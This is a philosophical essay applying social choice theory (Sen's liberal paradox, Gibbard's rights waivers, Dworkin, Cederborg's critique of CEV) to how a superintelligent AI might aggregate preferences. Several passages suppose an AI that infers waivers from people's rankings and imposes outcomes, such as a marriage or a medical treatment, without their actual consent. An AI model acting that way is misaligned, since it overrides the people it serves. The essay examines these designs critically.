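A designer who discounts wishes about other people's private lives must sometimes let the AI act against a unanimous preference, which violates the Pareto principle. Sen took his theorem to show that the principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, although he saw something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) sets out Sen's reasons and argues that liberals can keep the principle.

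### The reasons behind a preference

Sen objects that a ranking leaves out why people want things. In one of his examples, a poor man gains at a rich man's expense, either because the government gives him some of the rich man's wealth or because it lets him torture the rich man, which he enjoys. Sen supposes that each man is as satisfied in one case as in the other. Welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be judged only by how satisfied people are, then implies that the two cases are equally good, but few of us would agree.

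The weak Pareto principle is a mild form of welfarism. It ignores people's reasons for their preferences only when everyone ranks two states the same way, but those reasons may matter even then. For example, Prude and Lewd would both rather have Prude read the book (a) than have Lewd read it (b). Prude can't bear the thought of Lewd enjoying it, and Lewd would enjoy Prude's discomfort.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that such agreement gives society no reason to follow the preference. He assumes "ideally reflective individuals" who can defend what they prefer, so his argument applies directly to an AI that works from idealized preferences.

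The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Suppose they are disputing an island that is worth 1 to each of them and could split it for 0.5 each. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, but each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning the whole island, so each expects 0.7 from fighting and prefers war. If they had the same information and agreed on the odds, their expected gains from war would add up to 0.6, while splitting the island would give them 1 in total, so at least one side would rather split it.

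Idealization therefore removes this unanimity, which rests on a false belief. It may not remove the unanimity between Prude and Lewd, who can know all the facts and still want *a* for opposed reasons. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can occur without uncertainty, and theirs is such a case. Reflection might still change what the two men value.

Mongin's condition seems too strict if it requires everyone to have the same reasons. When you sell a bicycle, you want the money more than the bicycle, and the buyer wants the reverse. Your reasons differ, but that is no objection to the sale. Prude and Lewd's agreement is more troubling because each man wants outcome a because of what it does to the other. Lewd misses a book he would enjoy, and Prude suffers through one he detests. A limit on the Pareto principle should probably apply to reasons like these, but not to the reasons behind the bicycle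 sale.

### Letting people withhold a preference

In a 1976 paper, Sen proposed that people could limit the Pareto principle themselves. You can have a preference without wanting it to count when society decides what is better. Lewd may want Prude to read the book and still think that Prude should decide what Prude reads. Under Sen's conditional Pareto principle, society has to rank x above y only if everyone prefers x to y and wants that preference to count.

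Sen then defined a person as respecting other people's rights if the preferences she wants counted fit into a single ranking with everyone's protected preferences. In the *Lady Chatterley* case, Lewd's right puts b above c, the state in which nobody reads the book, and Prude's right puts c above a. The only ranking that fits both is b, c, a. Lewd's own ranking is a, b, c. If he respects Prude's rights, he will ask society to count his preference for b over c and disregard his preferences for a over b and a over c. Both men still prefer a to b, but this shared preference no longer binds society, which can rank b first.

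One such person is enough in a group of any size. Suppose the social ranking contained a cycle. Each step would be either a protected preference or a preference that everyone shares and wants counted. The person who respects rights wants all those shared steps counted, and they fit into one ranking with all the protected preferences. That ranking would then contain the whole cycle, which is impossible. Suzumura showed in 1978 that one such person is also enough for wider spheres, provided the rights do not form a cycle among themselves. Chang adds that it needn't be the same person every time, as long as somebody withholds her preference whenever unanimity would otherwise overrule a right.

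This requires less of people than Craven's tolerance does, because Lewd doesn't have to start wanting what Prude wants. It also requires less of idealization, since reflection could leave every meddling preference in place as long as one person in eight billion would rather hers not count. But an AI that acts on 99% agreement would need more than 1% of people to withhold their meddling preferences. The conflict also returns if nobody respects other people's rights, so the result isn't a guarantee.

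Chang doubts that Sen has limited the Pareto principle at all. If Lewd, all things considered, would rather leave Prude alone, then he does not really prefer a to b, and the ordinary principle does not require choosing a over b. Sen would reply that Lewd might still be happier in a, so a principle based on happiness or desire would still favor a.

For an AI, much depends on whether it asks people what they would like to see happen or what they would want it to do. Arbital defines CEV by the second question. Lewd might love to see Prude with the book and yet not want a superintelligence to arrange it. Yudkowsky's 2004 definition also says that people's wishes should be interpreted as they wish them interpreted, which leaves room for someone to ask that a wish not count. Putting the question this way might remove some of the unanimity that produces Sen's cycles, but it would not exclude the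 preferences of someone who wants the AI to enforce his views on his neighbors.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude some preferences whether or not the people who hold them agree. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant's preference for a law school that excludes Black students is personal if he holds it because the policy improves his own chances, and external if he holds it because he has contempt for Black people. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. Otherwise a Black applicant's prospects would depend on how much others respect him, as well as on how many people want the same place.

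Dworkin called counting external preferences "double counting". The philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that ignoring them would be undercounting, because it would deny equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase begs the question, since including these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count. Chang thinks the better reason to exclude them is that they conflict with the ideal behind adding up preferences, which is that everyone's interests matter equally.

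The economist John Harsanyi gave a similar reason for excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral obligations to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi already wanted social decisions to follow people's idealized or "true" preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He still thought he had to exclude antisocial preferences separately, so he evidently didn't expect better information to remove them.

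If we count only personal preferences, the conflict in Sen's example disappears. Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. On those grounds both prefer b to a, so the unanimous preference now supports their rights.

Dworkin also thought that democracies need rights partly because votes mix personal and external preferences and nobody can separate them afterward. A superintelligence that knew people's reasons might be able to leave out the external preferences directly. But it would need a better boundary than Dworkin's, which excludes even the preference of someone who lives simply so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who applied Dworkin's boundary would have a reason to make such people consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang would instead count moral convictions where they shape a person's own life and exclude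 them only where they concern how others live.

The boundary between personal and external preferences is also easy to evade. As Chang notes, if people enjoy having their external preferences satisfied, then every external preference is also a personal one. Prude, for example, could say that he only wants peace of mind.

### Making everyone worse off

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, think no such limit is justified. They claim that any method of judging policies that depends on anything besides each person's utility, meaning how well she does by her own preferences, will sometimes favor a policy that makes everyone worse off. The following version of their argument is based on Chang's report, with numbers added. Suppose everyone has a utility of 10 in both state y and state z, but society ranks y above z because y is fairer.

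1. Add a little of something that everyone likes to z. Call the result x, and suppose that everyone's utility in x is 10.01.
2. Everyone now prefers x to y.
3. If a small enough improvement to a state raises its social value only slightly, some addition is small enough to leave x below y.
4. Society then ranks y above x, although everyone prefers x.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people fully understand how each state affects them, so critics cannot answer their objection by calling the unanimous preference a mistake, and the objection applies unchanged to idealized preferences.

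The argument does assume that people might have any combination of preferences. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's utility, so one person who always prefers the fair outcome would prevent the conflict, much as one person who respects rights does in Sen's result. The third step also assumes that social value changes continuously, without sudden jumps. Chang rejects this and describes a procedure that ranks states by fairness, then corrects the ranking wherever it conflicts with the Pareto principle. A state that everyone prefers to a higher-ranked one moves up just far enough to pass it. In the example, x jumps over y as soon as everyone gains anything at all.

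Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a tiny change in one person's payoff can switch which principle applies. If everyone gains from a reform and one man gains only a penny, the Pareto principle determines whether to adopt it, but if he loses a penny instead, fairness does. Chang answers that these cases differ in kind because only a loss requires someone to make a sacrifice for other people's wishes, and this seems right. Anyone who gives one value strict priority over another has to accept switches like this, and many people do.

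Fairness still affects the outcome under Chang's procedure. Suppose that Prude and Lewd must also divide a fixed sum of money, and that Lewd maliciously enjoys seeing Prude poor. An AI that maximized total utility might give Lewd most of the money because it would count that enjoyment. In Chang's example, fairness requires equal shares and that Lewd read the book. Both men would rather have Prude read it, so the procedure has Prude read it instead but keeps the shares equal.

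That answers Kaplow and Shavell, but it doesn't give Sen what he wanted. If the three original states are the only options, Chang's procedure ranks them a, b, c, which is Lewd's own ranking. It puts a above c, although that choice was supposed to be Prude's. Chang accepts this because he thinks Prude would trade his right away. But an AI that followed the ranking would have Prude read the book whether or not he had agreed to a trade.

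The phrase "worse off" also needs care. Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from a principle about welfare, which would favor whatever makes everyone's life go better. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him. In b, Lewd reads a book he enjoys and Prude is spared one he detests. Both would rather have a, but it isn't obvious that either man's life goes worse in b. Prude's might if he lies awake thinking about Lewd reading the book, but if Lewd read it in secret, Prude wouldn't get his wish and wouldn't notice. The charge of making everyone worse off is serious when a unanimous preference reflects everyone's welfare, but much weaker when that preference consists of wishes about other people's lives.

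### A parliament that rewards malice

Counting every preference can be dangerous even when people are far from unanimous. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, examines a version of CEV that settles disagreements through a parliament. Each person has a delegate who represents her idealized preferences, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, with more votes giving an option a better chance, although no lottery takes place. This rule protects minorities from a bare majority, which, as Cederborg notes, could otherwise do whatever it liked to everyone else.

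If the delegates fail to agree, they must act as if one of them, chosen at random, would become dictator. This random-dictator baseline determines what each delegate will accept in a deal, and it favors people who want to do harm.

Yudkowsky rejected this baseline in his 2023 note on Arbital. If heaven is worth 1, and 1% of people want to create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, everyone else can expect to lose 0.01 from the lottery. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so they would give the malicious 1% all the resources in return for being left unharmed.

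The fanatics in Cederborg's own example sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible, and they consider nearly everyone a heretic. Suppose the worst punishment the AI can devise does a million units of harm to each heretic, and the fanatics have a 1% chance of getting it. For a heretic, that chance is about as bad as 10,000 units of certain harm, so the heretics' delegates would vote for a certain punishment of 9,000 units. The fanatics' delegates would agree if, as Cederborg assumes, they preferred a certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. Fanatics who wanted to do more harm could get the heretics' delegates to accept a harsher punishment.

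Everybody prefers the lesser punishment to the lottery, but for opposed reasons. The fanatics want the heretics to suffer, and the heretics fear something worse. Idealization doesn't help, because Cederborg assumes that the delegates represent people perfectly. The Pareto principle ranks the lesser punishment above the lottery, but it can't rank leaving the heretics alone above the punishment, because the fanatics object.

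### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg proposes changing which preferences the AI adopts. If a preference is about Steve, an ordinary man, the AI should ignore it unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to preferences about anyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics meets neither condition, so their delegates have nothing to threaten anyone with.

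The proposals for limiting preferences differ in whom they trust to draw the line.

| Proposal | Wishes about other people's lives that count |
|---|---|
| Sen (1976) | those that the person who has them wants to count |
| Dworkin | none |
| Harsanyi, in his earlier work | all but the malicious ones |
| Chang | all of them when everyone agrees, otherwise none |
| Cederborg | those that express concern, and those that the person they are about would approve |

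Sen's version relies on someone holding back, but Cederborg's rule does not, so it is a better fit for someone like Steve, who wants an opt-out because he doesn't trust the others.

Cederborg also argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can give individuals this kind of influence. Suppose a man called Dave cracks his knuckles, and billions of people would like him to stop. The AI has to decide whether to count their wishes. If it makes every decision by asking what the group wants, Dave has only one voice among billions, both in the decision about his knuckles and in the decision about whose wishes should count. Changing how the AI works out what the group wants doesn't help him. Cederborg applies this argument to all versions of CEV and to an AI that follows majority votes, and concludes that an AI with his rule would no longer be doing what a group wants.

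This conflict is different from the one in Sen's theorem. Dave wants to go on cracking his knuckles, so people aren't unanimous and the weak Pareto principle doesn't apply. Cederborg worries that a majority will overrule Dave. Sen's theorem shows that protecting Dave from the majority would leave another problem, because people who each have a protected choice can end up in a state that all of them like less than another.

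Cederborg's claim also depends partly on what it means to do what a group wants. A group might want each of its members to control his own affairs, as Yudkowsky expected humanity to do. An AI that did what this group wanted would let Dave crack his knuckles, but only as long as the others still wanted members to have that control. Cederborg is right that Dave would have no guarantee, but it seems too strong to say that he couldn't have any meaningful influence.

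### Testing the rule on the book and the walls

Cederborg says that an AI can give everyone this influence without treating anyone specially. Sen's theorem is a reason to check, since it shows that modest powers can conflict when several people have them. The rule can't create a contradiction by itself, because it only removes preferences before the AI combines the rest. A conflict could still arise if the designer also promised that each person would decide matters in her own sphere and that any remaining unanimous preferences would bind the AI.

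The rule works well in the *Lady Chatterley* case. Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book is about Lewd. If it comes from distaste, it isn't concern for Lewd's well-being, and Lewd presumably doesn't approve of it, so the AI ignores it. The AI also ignores Lewd's wish to watch Prude squirm. Without these wishes, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. Both men now prefer b to a, and the AI can rank the states b, c, a without violating anybody's right.

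The clause on approval complicates this a little. Both men like a better than b. If each knew that the AI would bring about a once they both approved of the other's meddling wish, both might approve. The AI would then count the two wishes, and the original unanimous preference would return. By approving, though, the men would come close to giving up their rights voluntarily, which is easier to defend than having the AI overrule them. (If the AI consults idealized approval instead of asking them, extrapolation again decides when a person's protection ends.)

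To apply the rule, the AI has to separate the part of a preference that is about someone else from the rest. It can do this in the profile where Ana and Ben each want pink walls but care more that the neighbor's are white. When two states differ only in Ana's walls, she prefers pink, whatever color Ben's are. The AI can therefore treat "pink for Ana" as her personal preference and use it even to compare states in which both houses differ. The same is true of Ben. Ana and Ben originally preferred "both white" to "both pink", but once the AI removes their wishes about each other's houses, they prefer "both pink" and the cycle disappears.

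This procedure fails when Ana wants her walls to match Ben's and he wants his to differ from hers. Her wish is about how the two houses compare, so it has no separate part about her own. If the AI treats her wish as being about Ben, it must ignore the wish, because the wish isn't concern for his well-being and he won't approve of it. It must ignore Ben's wish for the same reason, and could then paint both houses without regard to what either owner wants. If the AI treats each wish as being about that person's own house, both wishes count, and letting both people decide brings back Gibbard's cycle. Cederborg's rule can remove Sen's conflict, at least where people's preferences separate neatly, but it doesn't remove Gibbard's.

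Other preferences are hard to classify for more ordinary reasons. Someone sitting next to Dave who doesn't want to hear him crack his knuckles has a wish about her own ears, while someone on another continent who dislikes the idea has a wish about Dave. A vegan's wish that Steve not eat meat is about both Steve's diet and an animal. According to Arbital, strong opposition from a few people would probably be enough to protect animals under CEV. If the AI classified that opposition as wishes about meat-eaters, Cederborg's rule would remove it.

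### Concern for another person's welfare

The clause on well-being allows the AI to count people's kind wishes for others. An AI that always required Steve's approval could still act on his friends' wish that he recover from an illness, since he would presumably approve. But an infant may have no view about whose wishes the AI should consider.

But people also interfere with each other out of kindness. In Sen's original example, Prude worries about exposing a gullible Lewd to Lawrence's influence. Suppose his concern is sincere, and Lewd thinks the book would free Prude from inhibitions that make him miserable. Each man's wish about the other now passes Cederborg's test. The AI has to count their shared preference for a over b, which together with their rights produces the same cycle as before. Neither man is malicious, and they could agree on every fact and still have these preferences because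 their ideas of a good life differ.

The rule also does not help Mira, who refuses the memory treatment that she would want on reflection. The others wish her well, so the AI keeps all their preferences. In the mixed design, where her actual choice governs her sphere, the AI still faces a unanimous preference that conflicts with her refusal.

It also matters whose idea of well-being the AI uses. A fanatic might believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul. Better information would correct him if there are no souls, but he might instead believe that getting what one deserves is good for a person, whatever the facts are. Cederborg presumably wouldn't count that as concern for the heretic's well-being. If the AI uses Steve's own idea of well-being, the clause permits little that he wouldn't have approved anyway. If the AI uses its own theory, it can override Steve for the sake of a good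 he doesn't recognize.

A designer could narrow the clause so that a kind wish counts only if the person concerned hasn't refused it. Infants would still benefit from other people's concern, and Lewd could keep his book by refusing Prude's wish. But if Mira refused the treatment, the AI would have to let her memory fail, even though everyone, including Mira, would on reflection want it to step in.

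## Letting people waive their rights

Gibbard kept the Pareto principle and loosened the rights. He appealed to a tradition of free contract, in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it. If he gives up his right not to read it, nobody has overruled him, and the AI can have him read the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it.

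### Gibbard's rule

Suzumura states the rule formally. Suppose Ana has a right over states x and y and prefers x. Consider chains of available states that start at x. Each step must lead to a state that everyone prefers to the current one, or that somebody other than Ana prefers and has a right over the two states. If any such chain reaches a state z, different from y, that Ana likes no better than y, she waives her right to x over y. Otherwise she keeps it, and society may not choose y while x is available.

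In the *Lady Chatterley* case, Prude reads the book in state a, Lewd reads it in state b, and nobody reads it in state c. From best to worst, Prude ranks the states c, a, b, and Lewd ranks them a, b, c.

| Right | Where insisting on it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prude's, to c over a | Lewd's right replaces c with b, which Prude likes less than a | Prude waives |
| Lewd's, to b over c | their shared preference replaces b with a, which Lewd likes better than c | Lewd keeps his right |

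Lewd's right rules out c and the shared preference rules out b, so Prude reads the book. He gets his second choice, while Lewd gets his first without waiving anything. (From a, Prude's right would lead back to c, where Lewd started. Lewd would have to waive too if that counted, which is why z must differ from y.)

In Gibbard's example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for a judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin wants to stay single but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge.

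| Rank | Edwin | Angelina | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | nobody marries | Edwin marries Angelina | Edwin marries Angelina |
| Second | Edwin marries Angelina | the judge marries Angelina | the judge marries Angelina |
| Worst | the judge marries Angelina | nobody marries | nobody marries |

Edwin has a right to stay single, and Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge. All three would rather she married Edwin than the judge, which completes Sen's cycle. Under Gibbard's rule, Edwin waives his right and marries her, because if he insisted on staying single, Angelina would marry the judge. This seems less odd than making Prude read a novel he detests, probably because we imagine Edwin proposing.

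Gibbard proved that a rule can handle every profile, satisfy the Pareto principle and protect every right that its holder doesn't waive under this test. The rights may cover each person's whole sphere, so the theorem also deals with the earlier conflict between spheres, in which Ana wanted her walls to match Ben's and Ben wanted his to differ from hers.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. If every available state were ruled out, we could move from each state to one that rules it out until we completed a cycle. Suppose Ana's rights account for two or more of the moves. After each one, other people's rights and unanimous preferences lead to the state from which she next moves. Since she hasn't waived her rights, she must prefer each of these starting points to the one before, which is impossible in a cycle. So each person moves at most once. Anyone who moves once must like her starting point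 less than every other state in the cycle, so a unanimous preference can't have led to it. But any run of unanimous preferences would have to end at somebody's starting point, so the cycle can't contain any. It would have to consist only of people each changing their own affairs once. Those affairs would then never return to how they were, so there can be no cycle.

A drawback of the theorem is that waivers depend on which options are available. If Lewd can't get the book, only a and c remain, so Prude keeps his right and nobody reads it. Once Lewd can get the book, Prude's right lapses. An AI that controls whether Lewd can get the book therefore also controls whether Prude keeps his right.

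The rule can also take away more of people's rights than the conflict requires. Suppose a third person prefers b, where Lewd reads the book, to a, where Prude reads it. The preference for a over b is no longer unanimous, so society could choose b and respect everyone's rights. But Prude's waiver depends only on his own ranking and Lewd's right, so he still waives his right, and Gibbard's conditions would still let the AI make him read the book.

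### Kelly's corrections

The social choice theorist Jerry Kelly thought people should waive their rights less often. Under Gibbard's rule, Ana waives even if insisting would lead to something she likes exactly as much as y. Kelly objected that she loses nothing in that case, so she should waive only if insisting would leave her worse off. But Suzumura proved that no rule can meet this revised standard at every profile. Suppose Ana wants her walls to match Ben's and doesn't care which mismatch she gets, while Ben wants a mismatch and doesn't care which match he gets. Neither ever expects to end up worse off by insisting, so neither waives, and their rights rule out all four color schemes.

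Kelly also suggested that Ana needn't waive her right if she could repair the damage by using her rights again. This fails too, because whenever Ben repaints to differ, Ana can repaint to match, so each always sees a way to recover and keeps insisting on their rights. Suzumura compared the system to fragile glasswork that breaks while someone is adding the finishing touches.

He defended Gibbard's treatment of ties by arguing that working out when to insist on a right takes so much information that it isn't worth doing unless the person stands to gain. A superintelligence that did this work for people would remove that reason.

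Kelly also objected that each person expects the others to insist on their rights, without considering that they might waive theirs too. The following rankings show how this can go wrong.

| Rank | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both pink | Ana pink, Ben white |
| Second | both white | Ana white, Ben pink |
| Third | Ana white, Ben pink | both pink |
| Worst | Ana pink, Ben white | both white |

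When Ben's walls are pink, Ana would like hers to be pink too. She waives her right to paint them pink because Ben might respond by painting his white, which would give her the worst outcome. But Ben waives his right to switch to white, because Ana would then paint hers white too, which would give him his worst outcome. Ana has therefore given up her favorite color scheme for fear of something Ben won't do. An AI could advise her not to waive her right.

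Better prediction helps only up to a point. Suzumura also modeled two people who each predict how the other will respond to them. If both want pink walls for themselves but care more that their neighbor's walls are white, the model has two stable outcomes, "both white" and "both pink", and both people prefer "both white". If one wants only to match and the other only to differ, no outcome is stable.

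### Bluffing and holding out

According to Chang's summary, *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni 1976) showed that people can manipulate Gibbard's system by lying about their preferences. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she says so, Edwin can safely stay single too, and nobody marries. But if she pretends that she would accept the judge, Edwin waives his right to stay single and marries her, as she wanted.

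People who are free to choose may also refuse to waive their rights. According to Chang, *The right to give up rights* (Basu 1984) explored the incentives in any system of voluntary waivers. Suppose Ana and Ben each want pink walls at home but care more that the neighbor's walls are white. If Ben gives up all say over his walls and Ana keeps hers, she gets pink walls and a white house next door, her favorite outcome. Ben likewise gets his favorite if only Ana waives. Each therefore has a reason to let the other waive and then refuse to do the same.

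Gekker points out in *On the strategic inconsistency of the meta-rights approach* that Basu's theorem depends on a Nash-type equilibrium, in which each person takes the others' decisions as fixed. He tests the theorem with people who guess how others will respond, and also considers coalitions. A simpler remedy for Ana and Ben is a contract that binds neither of them unless both sign.

### Exchanging rights

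Alon Harel, a legal scholar, and Shmuel Nitzan, an economist, proposed that people exchange rights instead of giving them up. In Blau's sense of a stronger preference, Prude cares more about keeping Lewd from the book than about avoiding it himself, and Lewd cares more about Prude's reading than his own. Under the exchange, Prude decides whether Lewd reads, and Lewd decides whether Prude reads. Society then ranks the states a, c, b, without a cycle.

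Suzumura objects that letting one man decide what another reads is paternalism, which a liberal may regard as the worst kind of despotism. The swap also binds Prude after his reason for making it is gone. If he came to hate the book so much that he no longer cared what Lewd read, Lewd could still make him read it.

Suzumura also found a technical problem. In his example, there are five states, v, w, x, y and z. One person decides between x and y and between v and z, while another decides between v and x and between w and z. These rights are coherent. Both people want to trade y for z, and Harel and Nitzan's scheme would let them, so that the first decides between x and z and the second between w and y. Their rights are then no longer coherent, because the protected pairs of x, z and v form a loop, and some profile of preferences will turn that loop into a cycle.

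Selling the book is simpler. In *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, Schwartz supposes that Lewd owns the only copy and sells it to Prude, who locks it away. Prude gets his favorite outcome and Lewd gets a price he accepts. Schwartz thinks societies evolved private property and markets partly to stop conflicts like this one from spreading, and he complains that Sen's 1970 book never mentions private property.

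An advantage of the sale is that nobody needs to check whether Prude reads the book. But it requires a price that suits both men, and it works only while copies are scarce. If an AI could print another copy for Lewd, Prude's purchase would not keep him from reading it.

### Why Prude and Lewd might not sign

Chang defends Gibbard by arguing that liberals should respect people's decisions to waive their rights as well as to use them. He cites the philosopher Brian Barry, who held that liberalism protects a person's sphere against unwanted interference but doesn't stop her from trading away her rights over it. Sen agreed that people should generally be free to make such contracts, but doubted that Prude and Lewd would want to.

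A Lewd who respects Prude's rights would have a reason not to offer the bargain. Chang imagines Prude replying that Lewd isn't respecting his wishes, since Prude wants to waive the right that Lewd is anxious to protect. This is a fair answer to a Lewd who refuses for Prude's sake, but it doesn't answer one who simply doesn't want to be a person who makes such bargains.

The economist Dennis Mueller thought that whether Lewd violates the Pareto principle by refusing the trade depends on whether we treat his liberal values as part of his preferences or as a constraint on them. The contract doesn't require us to settle this question or to get everyone's approval. Chang notes that an outsider who disapproves of the trade can keep it from being a unanimous improvement, but he can't prevent it unless he has some right to do so. Among eight billion people, somebody will disapprove of nearly every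 trade, so contracts may achieve much in cases where the Pareto principle doesn't apply.

People may not reach an agreement, though. James Buchanan, the other economist who took up the debate with Sen in 1996, saw politics as a kind of exchange. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* describes people's rights as separate sets of permitted actions and accepts that using them may produce an outcome that nobody wants. A contract lets people move away from such an outcome, but only if they all sign.

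Sen's other objection was about enforcement. Once Prude has the book, Lewd may have no way to make sure he reads it. Somebody would have to watch Prude at home, and a society that routinely did this would not be very liberal.

Chang replies that this is a practical difficulty, which doesn't affect whether the trade would be good if it were possible. Sen conceded that a trade's failure doesn't show that its success would have been bad. But Chang treats surveillance as a difficulty in reaching *a*, when it also changes the outcome. "Prude reads the book while an inspector watches" is a different social state, and both men might like it less than *b*.

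### Waivers that nobody gave

A superintelligence would weaken most of the practical objections. It could work out every chain in Gibbard's rule, detect Angelina's bluff, and offer Ana and Ben a contract that takes effect only if both accept. It could also tell from Prude's eyes whether he was really reading, but watching him would be just as intrusive even if it were easy to do.

But an AI that followed Gibbard's rule literally might not ask anyone, because the rule infers waivers from people's rankings. It could declare Edwin married to Angelina without his agreement. If he objected, the AI could correctly reply that he prefers this to seeing her marry the judge and that his ranking implies a waiver.

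His ranking gives him a reason to waive his right, but he might not act on it, perhaps because he hopes Angelina will change her mind or because he thinks a marriage made to spite a judge would be a poor one. A full ranking might include such attitudes, and then the AI could predict his refusal. Even so, a correct prediction that someone will make a promise doesn't bind him, because he hasn't promised yet.

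Chang's defense of alienable rights also depends on people actually choosing. He thinks a person's decision whether to trade reveals their preference, all things considered, and that others must respect a refusal. This supports waivers that people give themselves, but Gibbard's theorem is about waivers that the rule computes. If Edwin must give his waiver himself, he may decline. Respecting his right and Angelina's then leaves her married to the judge, although all three would rather she had married Edwin. A designer who requires real consent therefore can't keep Gibbard's guarantee at every profile.

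A designer who wants consent could give the AI a list of who has waived their rights, separate from people's rankings and what each person chooses for her own life. If everyone waives, the AI follows their unanimous preferences. Otherwise, people get what they chose for themselves. These instructions can't contradict each other, because only one applies at a time.

People's choices can still conflict with their rankings. Two people might each rank sleeping on their stomachs above sleeping on their backs, but choose their backs anyway and waive nothing. The AI would then give both of them the outcome they rank last. Such people would not be eccentric in the mixed design, where rankings come from idealized selves and choices from actual ones, so we shouldn't ignore the case.

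Requiring consent for everything would be tiresome, and people often do without it in small matters. You might finish a friend's fries because you know he doesn't want them. An AI could likewise assume that someone has waived a right when the stakes are low and that person can easily undo the result. For anything more serious, it could find possible bargains and let the people involved decide whether to accept them.

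### When the idealized self signs

Mira refuses a memory treatment that idealized Mira would accept. Whether she waives her right to refuse depends on whether the AI uses her actual ranking or her idealized one in Gibbard's test.

If the rule uses the actual Mira's ranking, she keeps her right. Everyone's idealized preference leads from "no treatment" back to "treatment", but the rule doesn't count a return to the state she is trying to exclude. Her right therefore rules out "treatment", while the unanimous idealized preference rules out "no treatment", so the AI has nothing to choose. Gibbard's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the person with the right shares every unanimous preference.

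If the AI uses idealized Mira's ranking, she immediately waives the right to refuse the treatment, because she prefers the treatment. The same would happen whenever a person's idealized self disagreed with them. Actual people could then refuse only what their idealized selves would also refuse, so the mixed design would become the fully idealized one.

Chang noticed a similar problem with Harsanyi's idealized or "true" preferences. A Pareto principle based on them could justify forcing two people into a trade they refuse, or forbidding one they both want. Chang says anyone who dislikes this should blame the reliance on true preferences, not the Pareto principle. That doesn't help supporters of CEV much, because relying on such preferences is the point of their proposal.

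An idealized self could still be useful as an adviser. If Prude were about to sign a bargain that idealized Prude would regret, the AI could tell him so and let him decide.

### Waivers under threat

Gibbard's rule doesn't depend on why others would use their rights. Lewd would read the book whether or not it bothered Prude, and Angelina would marry the judge because she prefers him to being single, so neither is threatening anyone. But suppose Lewd finds the book dull and would read it only to make Prude read it instead. Bluffing won't work on an AI that has his true ranking, so Lewd might ask it to bind him to read the book unless Prude does. The threat would then be real, and Prude would have as much reason to waive his right as before.

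*Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) points out that the principle of free contract presupposes some account of what is voluntary and what is coercive, and that economists have said little about this even though much of their subject rests on the principle. The paper uses only the Pareto framework to look for general rules on when to set free contracts aside.

An AI might be able to use a fairly simple test and ignore a waiver if the other person would not have done what he threatened except to get it. This protects Prude from the bored Lewd but not from the original one. It would also reduce the bargaining power of people who threaten harm to get concessions. It wouldn't affect fanatics who sincerely want to do the harm, because they would do it anyway.

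A waiver can also be unfree even if no one in particular threatens the signer and each contract may look harmless by itself. If most people sign away their right to refuse the AI's medical advice in return for better care, and the clinics for everyone else close, the last few will sign because they have nowhere else to get care.

### Waivers that cannot be revoked

One advantage of computed waivers is that they expire. The rule recomputes them from people's current rankings, so Prude regains his right if he stops minding what Lewd reads. A contract has to be harder to undo, because Lewd won't hand over the book if Prude can take it and then change his mind.

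Some bargains therefore have to bind people, but how long they bind matters. Prude's bargain lasts an afternoon. A person who lived for a million years under a superintelligence could be bound by a promise she made when she was very different. Some waivers also remove the wish to revoke them. If Ana let the AI alter her brain so that she never minded its decisions, her later contentment would be poor evidence that she had chosen well.

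Mira's case is harder. At sixty, with her memory intact, she might sign an instruction to treat her if her memory ever failed, whatever she said at the time. This would be a real waiver, made because she expected to refuse. If she does refuse at seventy, the AI has to choose between two preferences she actually held. She understood the question better when she signed, but the older Mira will have to live with the decision.

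A designer could make waivers expire after a fixed time, let people buy their way out, or forbid people to waive the right to opt out, much as Mill thought that freedom did not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. I doubt a promise of an opt-out would be worth much without some such limit. But every such limit forbids some bargains. If Ana and Ben want to bind themselves forever, and everyone else on reflection agrees that they should be able to, an AI that refuses is acting against a unanimous preference.

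## Rights as permitted actions instead of outcomes

Sen, Gibbard and most of their critics treat a right as a power over the social ranking. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he described rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. Suppose someone has a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts. The outcomes in which that person lives in New York are then no longer options, so society has no reason to rank them.

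On this view, people use their rights first, and society needs to rank only the options their choices leave open. Suppose Ana paints her walls pink and Ben paints his white. If the town still has to decide whether to build a road, it compares building the road with not building it, given those wall colors. It doesn't need to judge whether white walls in both homes would have been better.

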